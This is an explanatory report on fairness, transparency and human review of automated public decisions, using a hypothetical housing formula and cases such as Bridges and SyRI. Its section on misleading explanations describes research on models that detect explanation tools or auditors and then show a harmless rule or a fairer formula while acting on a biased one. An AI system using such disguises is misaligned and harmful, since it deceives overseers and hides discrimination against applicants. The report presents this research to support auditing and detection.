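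Green recognises the value of discretion in public services but doubts that reviewers can exercise it properly alongside an algorithm. In simulated sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score. A housing caseworker who sees "32, refuse" may similarly pay more attention to children, rent and arrears than to the locks. The council can test this too, by planting files that contain a compelling fact that the formula leaves out and counting how many reviewers act on it. If the council justifies human review by the need for discretion, it still has to show that reviewers exercise that discretion properly.

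Accountability depends on what a person controls. A caseworker can fairly be held accountable for not making a phone call if there was time to make it. Whoever set the weights, the threshold and the two-minute limit per file is responsible for them. Including the reviewer's name on the letter is useful to the applicant, but it shouldn't replace the name of the manager who approved the system.

The most persuasive argument for human review is that it gives people a hearing, which they may be entitled to even if it rarely changes the result. This argument doesn't support review by a caseworker who only confirms scores on a screen, without hearing from anyone. That may be why, in the experiment with Kim, the imaginary bank customer, a right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer and human oversight did not. An organisation should have to show that hearings take place and that the person who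 listens can change the decision, but it shouldn't have to prove that hearings reduce its error rate before offering them.

Green's test should also compare the system with caseworkers who don't use a formula. They make mistakes too, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. It would be a mistake to reject a system because its reviewers add little if the alternative was an office of unaided caseworkers that made 900 errors. The council should measure the errors made by the formula alone, the caseworkers alone, and the two together.

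The council can do most of this before the formula affects anyone. Caseworkers could decide live applications as usual for a few months while the formula calculates scores that nobody acts on. Separately, reviewers could work through a few hundred test files with planted errors. Green doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and the amount ought to depend on the decision. For emergency housing, the council could reasonably set a minimum share of wrongful refusals that reviewers must catch, publish it in advance, and leave the formula switched off until they reach it.

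## What do fairness and transparency require of public authorities?

A borrower refused a loan by one bank can try another, but the housing applicant can apply only to the council that runs the scheme where the family lives. The bank can also refuse for almost any commercial reason that isn't discriminatory. The council acts unlawfully if it uses its powers or money for purposes other than those for which Parliament gave them. Applicants' consent doesn't solve this, since someone about to lose a home is hardly free to say no.

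Public authorities must therefore comply with two bodies of law. Data protection law applies to them much as it does to a bank, with a few special rules. Public law also governs how officials use their powers. Most of it applies whether a computer or a caseworker made the decision, so it covers many people whom the rules on solely automated decisions do not protect.

### Lawful, fair and transparent use of data

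Article 5 of the GDPR, in both its UK and EU versions, requires controllers to use personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". This requirement applies however much a caseworker contributed to the decision. Its wording is vague, so regulators and courts have had to work out what it means in practice.

The ICO interprets fairness as handling data in ways people would reasonably expect and avoiding effects on them that the controller can't justify. Suppose families once told a council how many children they had so that it could offer them a flat of the right size. Few would expect the council to use the same record years later to decide whether they get emergency help. The council could probably justify this if it told applicants and checked that the record was current. It could hardly justify using the records if it knew they were wrong for one family in ten. Article 5 separately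 requires data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

The rules for public authorities differ most from those for firms on what makes the use of personal data lawful. Every use needs a legal basis, and a council usually relies on the public-task basis in Article 6. This requires that the use be necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority, and that the law provide for that task. An authority can't rely on "legitimate interests", the flexible basis that many firms prefer, when it performs its public tasks. Because the use must be necessary, the council has no basis for adding school records or debt data to the score if it could run the scheme just as well without them.

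### The right to object

An authority that relies on the public-task basis must also deal with objections, even where a caseworker was meaningfully involved. Under Article 21, the person must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the right expressly covers profiling. Unless the authority needs the data for legal claims, it must prove that it has compelling grounds to continue processing the data. A general wish to handle requests quickly is unlikely to be enough.

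Suppose an applicant left a violent partner last month and the housing records still describe the old household. She writes: "I object to your using my housing record to score me, because it describes a home I had to leave." Under Article 18 she can also ask the council to restrict its use of the data, with some exceptions, while it considers the objection. If the council accepts her objection, it has to assess her request without the score, so in practice a person does it.

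Objecting is an indirect route to human review, and it has limits. An objection stops a use of data but doesn't cancel a decision the council has already made, so it works best before the refusal. The council must tell her about the right no later than its first communication with her, clearly and separately from other information, but people easily overlook such notices. If she objects too broadly, she may leave the council without the facts it needs to award her anything. She also has no right to object if the council can rely on a legal obligation instead of a public task, as it might if a statute fixed exactly who qualifies.

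### Impact assessments

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before a controller starts any use of data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It always requires one when a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on that evaluation. This provision doesn't include the word "solely", so it can also cover a score that a caseworker merely considers.

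The council has to describe the scheme, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to applicants and set out what it will do about them. Where appropriate, it must ask for the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains despite these measures, it must consult the ICO before starting the scheme. The GDPR doesn't require the council to publish the assessment. An assessment that staff write after signing the contract is unlikely to change much.

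### Reasons and the duty to keep an open mind

English law does not impose a general duty on public authorities to give reasons, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Doody* (1993), a case about life-sentence prisoners. But courts require reasons where fairness calls for them, and many statutes also require them. If the council's scheme were part of its homelessness duties, section 184 of the Housing Act 1996 would require it to give written reasons for a refusal, whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

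The standard also differs from that of a data protection notice. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main points in dispute. An applicant who wrote "my landlord has changed the locks" has put a point in dispute. The reply "You scored 32 and needed 40" explains the score but not what the authority concluded about the locks.

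The formula cannot take the locks into account. This raises a more serious problem, because an authority with discretion may adopt a policy but may not apply it rigidly. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing under £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to keep its threshold, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

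The council's threshold of 40 is the same kind of rule. If a computer refuses everyone below it, nobody listens to the applicant, so the council could breach public law even while complying with Article 22C. A later human review might cure this if the reviewer can depart from the formula, but a court could still hold that the council should have listened the first time. The objection doesn't arise where Parliament has fixed the entitlement. If a statute gives every family with two children a set payment, the authority has no discretion to restrict, and a computer can apply the rule as lawfully as a clerk, provided the law allows a computer to decide.

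The law on that last condition is unsettled. For social security, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Most authorities have no such provision. In Australia, a tax office computer generated a letter that appeared to waive interest on a man's debt. A federal appeal court held in *Pintarich* (2018) that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the man lost the waiver. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to automated decisions. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, still lists as an unanswered question in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) whether an authority may lawfully use such a system to carry out a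 particular statutory function.

### Does the official know enough about the tool?

A caseworker who genuinely considers a score may still know almost nothing about how reliable it is. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this is covered by the duty to take reasonable steps to inform oneself, which dates from *Tameside* (1976). In that case, a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the Secretary of State ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with the selection. The House of Lords held that he had failed in this duty because he had never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

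Huq would extend the duty to inquire from the facts of the case to the tool. If an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, and the more heavily officials rely on it, the more they should know about it. The housing office would therefore need to find out how often the formula wrongly refuses people before asking caseworkers to act on "32, refuse". Planting errors to measure how many the caseworkers catch would be good evidence that the council had inquired.

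The courts demand little inquiry from authorities. Later cases leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to ask, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can be adequate, because information about reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials depend heavily on the system. That is a fair reading of the principle, but a council that had bought a widely used product and read the supplier's test results would have a decent chance of persuading a judge that it had done enough.

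### The equality duty and *Bridges*

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, also requires authorities in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A court has already applied the duty to software. The duty concerns how an authority makes decisions, so an authority can breach it without discriminating against anyone. An authority can't delegate the duty to a supplier.

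South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, among Christmas shoppers in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. In *Bridges* (August 2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds. The legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to deploy the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The impact assessment was deficient because the police had wrongly assumed that they were not infringing the right to privacy. The police had also breached the equality duty.

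The Court of Appeal found a breach because the police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was in fact biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of the data it used to train the system. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it didn't help the police to perform their own duty. The police had some figures on false alerts, but the system almost immediately deleted the images of people who triggered no alert, so nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of everyone it had scanned. Without that information, the police couldn't tell from the figures whether the system made mistakes about some groups more often.

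The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this argument, noting that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. An authority therefore can't discharge the equality duty by pointing to a human reviewer, even if the reviewer's involvement would take the decision outside Article 22A.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory did the kind of testing the judgment calls for, on the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. At or above the recommended setting, differences in false matches between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but at lower settings the system produced more false matches for Black people. A supplier's general assurance that a product is unbiased would not reveal this, because the result depends on a setting that the police choose.

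Under *Bridges*, the housing council has to check how its formula affects different groups, even though the formula doesn't use ethnicity or disability. A disabled applicant may spend much of a moderate income on care, which isn't counted in the rent share. To see whether this matters, the council would need to compare results for disabled and non-disabled applicants, and it may not have collected the data.

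### Freedom of information and the transparency standard

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask the council whether it made such checks and request the formula, the supplier's contract, the test results or the impact assessment. They don't have to give a reason, and the council normally has 20 working days to answer. It may withhold information on several grounds, including harm to commercial interests, but usually only if the public interest favours secrecy. Applicants who want their own file need to use the right of access instead. Requests for the formula also depend on someone already suspecting that there is one.

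The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing what a tool does, why an organisation uses it and how it affects decisions. The government publishes the completed records online so that people do not have to guess. The ATRS has existed since November 2021, and in February 2024 the government made it mandatory for its departments, with public-facing agencies to follow. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), the requirement covers tools that interact directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects them. This includes tools that score or sort within a process where a person makes the decision. One of the policy's examples is a machine learning score that sets people's priority for a public service.

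In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray told an MP that the standard is mandatory under government policy, not legislation. A refused applicant therefore can't sue over a missing record. The government enforces the standard through spending controls, so a team that wants money for a tool must first commit to publishing a record. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the guidance for those teams, is milder, since a team that answers "no" isn't automatically rejected if it explains why.

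*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government had published 125 records by April 2026. It also reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover tools that departments had not identified by then. Murray conceded that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government, so nobody can say what share of them the 125 records cover. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity's own register listed 55 tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025, but the two lists have different criteria.

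The mandate also doesn't cover the authorities that people deal with most. Councils may publish records but don't have to, so the housing formula could stay unrecorded. Publication is also optional for the police. In its *Response* to an information request, DSIT, the department then in charge of the standard, counted two police records in 2024, neither for live facial recognition.

Existing records may omit information under exemptions that follow freedom of information law, and departments can describe a tool more vaguely to protect security or stop people gaming it. But the policy is fairly strict about trade secrets. It warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the standard, and it tells authorities to make clear what transparency they expect when they invite suppliers to bid. A police force that had done this before buying facial recognition would have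 been better placed than the force in *Bridges*.

Even a complete ATRS record explains only the system as a whole, not individual decisions. In November 2024 an MP asked about requiring public bodies to proactively explain individual decisions that AI had made or supported. The minister replied by pointing to departments' work on ATRS records (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The housing applicant could learn from those records that a formula exists, but not that it counted one child.

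### The Dutch risk model that nobody could check

The Dutch government deliberately kept its System Risk Indication (SyRI) model secret. SyRI combined records from different authorities on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and education to identify people who might be committing fraud. If the model flagged someone, officials received a risk report and could investigate. The government didn't tell people that it had scored them, and it refused to disclose the risk indicators because fraudsters might adapt to them.

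Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. But the law had to strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, and they found it "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government maintained that the model didn't use deep learning. The court couldn't check this because it had not seen the model. The legislation also left room for more advanced methods later.

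The secrecy also prevented anyone from ruling out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, so the model might have linked fraud to poverty or a migrant background, and nobody outside could test whether it did. The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, because it could decide the case without answering. A model that only tells officials whom to investigate can therefore be unlawful even if an official makes every later decision. The government did not appeal. (SyRI was a different system from the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.)

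The ruling doesn't bind UK courts, but UK authorities must respect the same Article 8 under the Human Rights Act 1998. The ruling also doesn't require authorities to publish every fraud indicator. The Dutch government reasonably worried that people would game the system, and the court might have accepted some secrecy if an independent body had examined the model or if the people it flagged had been told, but the SyRI law provided too little of either safeguard.

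### The French duty to explain an algorithm in detail

Under French law, a public authority may automate only the decisions it can explain. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect, upheld a data protection law that let public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). It upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm. The person can appeal to the authority, which can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm also may not use sensitive data, such as health data.

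The Council added that the authority must control the system and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it applied the system to them. The Council therefore concluded that an authority can't let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would breach a legally protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

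A model that staff retrain and approve before each release would not fall under this second ban. The authority would still have to explain the model's results in detail, which it could do for the housing formula but hardly for a language model that assessed the application itself. The French approach to secrecy is also stricter than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A French public authority that wants to keep its method secret must have people make the decisions, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a court weighs trade secrets against the person's interests after the decision.

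France's administrative code supplies the details, and here the rules extend to decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help. Any individual decision based on an algorithm must carry a notice that says so and mentions the right to ask for more. On request, the authority must supply four things, subject to secrets protected by law:

| The authority must supply | In the housing case |
|---|---|
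| How far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision | The score settled the refusal, or a caseworker considered it after a phone call |
| The data it processed and their sources | One child, from the housing records, and a rent share of 44%, from the application form |
| The parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person | 10 × 1, 0.5 × 44 and 15 × 0 |
| The operations it carried out | It added up the points and compared the total with 40 |

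The last column contains almost everything that, on the ICO's reading, Article 22C requires in a letter about a solely automated decision in the UK. In France, the applicant could get the same information from the office where a caseworker opens every file. The weakness is that the applicant has to ask for it, although the notice tells them that they can. Since July 2020, solely automated decisions without the notice have been void, which gives authorities a strong reason to include it.

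Larger authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online. Lawmakers exempted the methods universities use to rank applicants. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this exemption only on condition that each university publish its criteria afterwards and state how far it had used an algorithm.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Banks and insurers will have to do the same for systems used for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

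The authority must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the regulator that supervises the AI market. If a data protection impact assessment already covers part of this, the authority only needs to add the rest.

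The Article 27 assessment covers harms that a data protection assessment can easily miss, such as the effect of a wrongful refusal on a family's housing. But the authority is judging its own project, and the article doesn't require the regulator to approve the assessment. Public bodies must also register their use of these systems in an EU database with a summary of the findings, which outsiders can examine, except for entries on policing and migration, which are not public. None of this is urgent yet, because the duty is among the high-risk rules that legislators postponed to December 2027.

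### Reform in the UK

The most concrete change under way in the UK is a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO must produce under section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018 and regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code must give guidance on good practice in using personal data to develop and use these systems, and must cover children's data (Digital Watch, *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*). Breaking such a code is not in itself unlawful, but courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, so it will carry more weight than the ICO's ordinary guidance. In February 2026, its timing was still unclear (Slaughter and May, *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*).

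The code can't settle whether a computer may exercise a discretion or how much an official must know about a tool, because those are questions of public law. The Law Commission plans to address them. It says that creating a coherent framework for automated decisions is arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law", and it considers judicial review poorly suited to examining such decisions. The Commission plans to start by identifying the main systems in government and the legal barriers they face. The project could lead to a general framework, reforms for particular departments or only a guide to best practice.

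A separate Law Commission project covers internal reviews of public decisions, which settle far more benefits, tax and immigration disputes than tribunals do. The project may matter as much to refused applicants, since an internal review is the only reconsideration most of them will get.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the present law as patchy and confused and calls for faster action, including an AI Bill and a new regulator. It objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to find the risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers. Such duties would have helped South Wales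 Police, who couldn't get the facts they needed from their supplier. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights on human rights and AI* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Should public bodies have the wider permission?

The 2025 Act lets authorities automate significant decisions without a law that authorises it, unless the decisions involve special category data. Critics think this is the wrong direction, particularly for the state. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the human rights committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reports. In a House of Lords debate on a private member's bill that would have required public bodies to assess and record their algorithms, a speaker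 argued that citizens needed more protection and that ministers were weakening it. The speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, cites a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that the safeguards around automated decisions exist only in data protection law.

That warning overlooks the public-law duties, but it is right about which protections an individual can use in practice. An applicant can write a letter demanding reasons and human intervention under Article 22C. Enforcing the rule against rigid policies usually requires judicial review, which means going to court within three months at most, with a lawyer and the risk of paying the council's costs. The critics' best point is that when automation needs a law, legislators can debate it before anyone is refused. Safeguards that begin after a refusal depend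 on the refused person to use them, and someone losing their home may not manage to.

The government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged useful automation, and that people can still contest any significant automated decision about them. The old rule was also weaker than critics of the change tend to assume. Under the ICO's earlier guidance, a general statutory or common-law power could count as authorisation even if no law mentioned automation, so Parliament rarely held the debate that these critics say has been lost. When an authority did rely on legal authorisation, the person had one month from being notified to ask for a reconsideration. Article 22C sets no such deadline and, on the ICO's reading, also requires an explanation.

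The wider permission is easiest to defend for awards. Requiring an Act of Parliament before the council could automate them would delay help for families and protect hardly anyone. Automated refusals are harder to defend, because the formula can't take account of the locks. Parliament could have widened the permission for awards and kept the old restriction for refusals. Instead it widened the permission for both, and left the courts to decide how far the rule against rigid policies still stops a council from refusing people by computer alone.

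## Can an explanation show that a decision was fair?

A council could send every refused applicant an accurate and detailed letter while wrongly refusing disabled people twice as often as everyone else. Whether it treats people fairly depends partly on what "fair" means. Fair handling of personal data means using it in ways people would reasonably expect, without harming them unjustifiably. A fair hearing means people learn the reasons for a decision, can respond to them, and can reach someone able to change the result. Equal treatment of groups means the system doesn't put any group, such as disabled people or an ethnic minority, at a disadvantage the council can't justify.

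An explanation contributes most to a fair hearing, because people can't reply to reasons they haven't seen. But it doesn't prove that anyone will consider their reply. How the council handled earlier applicants' replies, including how many refusals it reversed, would be better evidence.

A letter that gives the source of each fact also helps people notice when the council has used their data in a way they didn't expect. It helps them less in judging whether the council needed the data, because that depends on how well the scheme would work without it.

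A letter explaining the decision about one person is almost no help in showing whether people were treated equally. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination* treats any use of AI that leads to unjust discrimination as a violation of the fairness principle in data protection law. But an organisation that complies with data protection law may still breach the Equality Act, or the other way round. The ICO also warns against reducing fairness to statistics. A recruiter can measure whether its software shortlists too few women, but the figure won't show whether the candidates are suitable or the terms of employment are decent.

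### One hundred and fifty accurate letters

Suppose the council's scheme is meant for people who can't cover their rent after essential costs. Of the applicants who meet that test, 500 are disabled and 500 are not. The formula wrongly refuses 100 of the disabled applicants and 50 of the others, so the error rates are 20% and 10%.

All 150 people get a letter with their score, the three inputs, the source of each input and the threshold of 40, and every fact in the letters is correct. One letter goes to a disabled woman with one child, no arrears notice, an income of £2,000 a month and rent of £880. Her rent share is 44%, so she scores 32. But she also spends £800 a month on care. Her rent is 73% of the £1,200 she has left, and if the formula used that figure, she would score about 47 and get support.

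She may well notice that the council ignored her care costs, and she may win if she contests the refusal. But she can't tell from her letter that the council makes this kind of mistake with one in five eligible disabled applicants. Her neighbour, whom the council wrongly refused for another reason, gets a letter that cites the same three neutral factors.

Collecting the letters wouldn't be enough either. A charity that obtained all 150 would know that 100 were sent to disabled people, but not how many eligible disabled people had applied. If 1,000 had applied, the same 100 letters would mean an error rate of 10%, no worse than for anyone else. To calculate the rate, someone has to know which applicants were eligible, including those who never got a refusal letter, and which of the eligible applicants were refused and which are disabled.

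The groups also have to be large enough. A gap between wrongful refusal rates of 10% and 20% could easily arise by chance with 50 people in each group, but hardly ever would with 500.

### How a permitted input can stand in for ethnicity

The council's formula could discriminate even if it doesn't use disability or ethnicity. The ICO calls leaving out such characteristics "fairness through unawareness" and explains that it fails because other inputs are often closely correlated with the missing characteristic and act as proxies for it. For example, if women in some sector work part-time more often than men, software that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate against women even if it has no record of who is a woman.

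The arrears notice could do the same in the housing formula. Two families might both be three months behind with the rent, but one gets 15 points because its housing association sends formal notices, while the other gets none because its landlord, a man who owns two flats, sends text messages. If families from one ethnic minority in this district rent mostly from small landlords, perhaps 80% of white families in arrears have a formal notice but only 40% of the minority families do. White families would then get an average of 12 points for the notice and minority families 6, for the same debt.

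Deleting ethnicity from the data would change nothing, because the formula never used it. Deleting the notice would close this gap but stop the council from taking debt into account. Accepting other proof of arrears, such as bank statements, would be better.

The problem is easy to miss even though this formula is completely transparent. It is much harder to find in a model with several hundred inputs, because the model can combine inputs that look harmless separately. A model can also learn bias from past decisions. The ICO describes a bank whose system gives women lower credit scores, perhaps because the bank rejected women more often in the past or has lent to too few of them to predict their repayments well. The council's weights came from past awards, so they may preserve earlier caseworkers' prejudices.

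Removing a characteristic can preserve unequal treatment. The formula gives the woman with care costs an inaccurate score because it has no information about those costs. Subtracting them from her income would make the score more accurate and narrow the gap between the groups. But care costs can reveal information about a person's health, so the change could bring the decision under the stricter rule in Article 22B.

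A difference between groups can be lawful. The ICO notes that equality law may permit a system that disadvantages women if using it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. But the council can't make that argument until it knows the difference exists.

### Explanations built to mislead

The explanations discussed so far have been honest, but in 2019 two groups of researchers showed how an organisation could produce false ones that look convincing. Neither group accused a real organisation of doing this.

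In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that faces complaints about an unfair model and looks for a fairer-looking one to show the complainants instead. They trained a complex model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people they treated as complainants, the share the model predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women.

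They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that could pass for an explanation of the model. The search penalised a list for disagreeing with the model, for treating the groups differently and for being long. The best list agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but had a gender gap of only 5.8 points. On criminal records from Florida, they found a list that reduced a racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases.

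The researchers found it easier to produce a fair-looking explanation for an individual than for a group. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, they found a rule list that also rejected her and showed no gender gap among people similar to her. A single explanation for a group has to fit everyone in it, but a company that answers people one at a time can give each of them a different explanation. People who compared their explanations might notice that the rules didn't match, but most people never see anyone else's.

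In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked the explanation software instead. LIME and SHAP both run the system on altered copies of a person's file, many of which don't resemble any real person's file. For example, an altered housing file might list 1.4 children and 0.3 arrears notices.

The researchers built systems that exploited this. One of them classified real defendants as high-risk purely because they were African American. When it detected an artificial file, it switched to a harmless rule based on a made-up input unrelated to race. Because the tools tested it mostly with artificial files, their explanations described the harmless rule.

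With one decoy input, the trick made LIME rank the decoy as the most important input, instead of race or gender, for every test case in two datasets and for 91% of cases in a third. It succeeded against SHAP in 84% to 100% of cases, but the disguised systems then made different decisions from the openly biased ones for 9% to 25% of real people. A disguise designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, so an auditor who picks a tool without announcing it has some protection.

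In the EU, either trick would breach the duty to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". The difficulty is catching it.

### Can anyone detect a false explanation?

Researchers have had some success defending LIME and SHAP against the attack. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a method that finds and removes abnormal files among the altered copies. The method detected the attack and recovered the inputs that actually mattered, more easily for SHAP than for LIME. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists other defences, several of which make the altered files more realistic so that a system can't distinguish them from real ones.

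Substitute models have proved harder to detect. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that a misleading substitute could also justify later decisions about other people, and could be carried over to a different model. The 2019 experiments had suggested a weakness, because the rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the complainants they were made for, but the 2021 paper concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later proof showed that an auditor who relies on explanations produced afterwards, without inspecting the model itself, can still be deceived even if everyone can see the system's results.

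An auditor who tests the system directly can also be deceived. Suppose the council gives the auditor a web page for submitting test applications, but connects the page to a fairer formula than the one it uses on the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proved that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect this, however many tests they run. Even an imperfect second source makes detection possible if the audited organisation doesn't control it. In an experiment on census data, the researchers caught the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. For the council, the second source could be refusal letters that applicants bring to advice charities.

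Most councils have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. But the experiments show that an explanation with no sign of race or disability isn't evidence that the system treats people equally, and neither regulators nor councils buying software should accept it as such.

### What would show equal treatment?

The most direct test is to compare error rates between groups. The council takes a random sample of applications, accepted and refused, from each group. Caseworkers who can't see the score check whether each family qualified. The council then calculates what share of the eligible families in each group the formula refused.

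It is tempting to compare award rates instead, since nobody has to establish the right answer. A common American rule of thumb raises the alarm if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, note that several sets of rules use this threshold. Here is how the council would do if 1,000 people from each group applied and the formula made no wrongful awards:

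| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 50 |
| Awards | 400 | 450 |
| Award rate | 40% | 45% |
| Share of eligible people refused | 20% | 10% |

The disabled applicants' award rate is 89% of the others', so the council passes comfortably while making twice as many mistakes about them.

The two measures can also conflict, as the ICO warns. If only 250 of the 1,000 disabled applicants were eligible and the formula wrongly refused 10% of the eligible people in both groups, it would make 225 awards to disabled applicants and 450 to the others. Error rates would be equal, but award rates would be very unequal. The council could equalise award rates only by refusing more people who qualify or accepting more who don't. For a scheme with a defined test of need, error rates among eligible people seem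 the better measure. Award rates are still worth checking, because the test of need may be unfair.

In a matched-case test, a tester submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's ethnicity or a name that suggests it, to see whether that change alone affects the result. This is a good test of a caseworker or a language model, but it is useless for the housing formula, which always passes because it has no input for either. To detect an input that stands in for ethnicity, the council has to match people on their real circumstances, for example by comparing the points received by families with the same verified debt.

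Someone independent should choose the cases. If an auditor asks the council for 200 files on eligible people from each group, the council could include 20 wrongful refusals in each set. Every file would be genuine, and both error rates would appear to be 10%. Lafargue and colleagues studied how an organisation could select such a sample while keeping it as similar as possible to the full data, and found that statistical checks sometimes fail to detect the manipulation. A regulator can run those checks only with access to the full data.

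The council should then publish the rates for each group, with the sample sizes, the date and its definition of an error. It should also repeat the test, since a new landlord or a change in the records can affect the results. For recruitment, the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) calls for regular testing for bias, and suggests that employers consider monthly reviews and ask developers about their own tests.

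### The sensitive data that tests require

To compare disabled applicants with others, the council has to know who is disabled. Information about disability usually counts as health data, so the restrictions on special category data apply. Those restrictions also cover ethnicity, but not age or sex. An organisation that avoids collecting such data to protect people's privacy can't find out whether it discriminates against them.

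UK law lets organisations run these tests, but they need one of the general legal grounds for using special category data. The ICO points out that none of these grounds is specifically about testing a system for discrimination. It gives the example of an employer that asks a sample of job applicants about their religion to check whether its CV-scoring software discriminates on that basis. The employer can rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 for reviewing equality of opportunity or treatment. That condition doesn't cover decisions about particular people, so the council could use it to test the formula but not to adjust one applicant's score.

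The EU has recently made testing for bias easier. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to find and correct bias. The AI Omnibus replaced that rule with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The legislators' example was eligibility and risk-scoring tools that could prevent certain groups from accessing public services. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

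*Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the organisation to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also limit and document who has access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection regulators had asked for such limits in January 2026.

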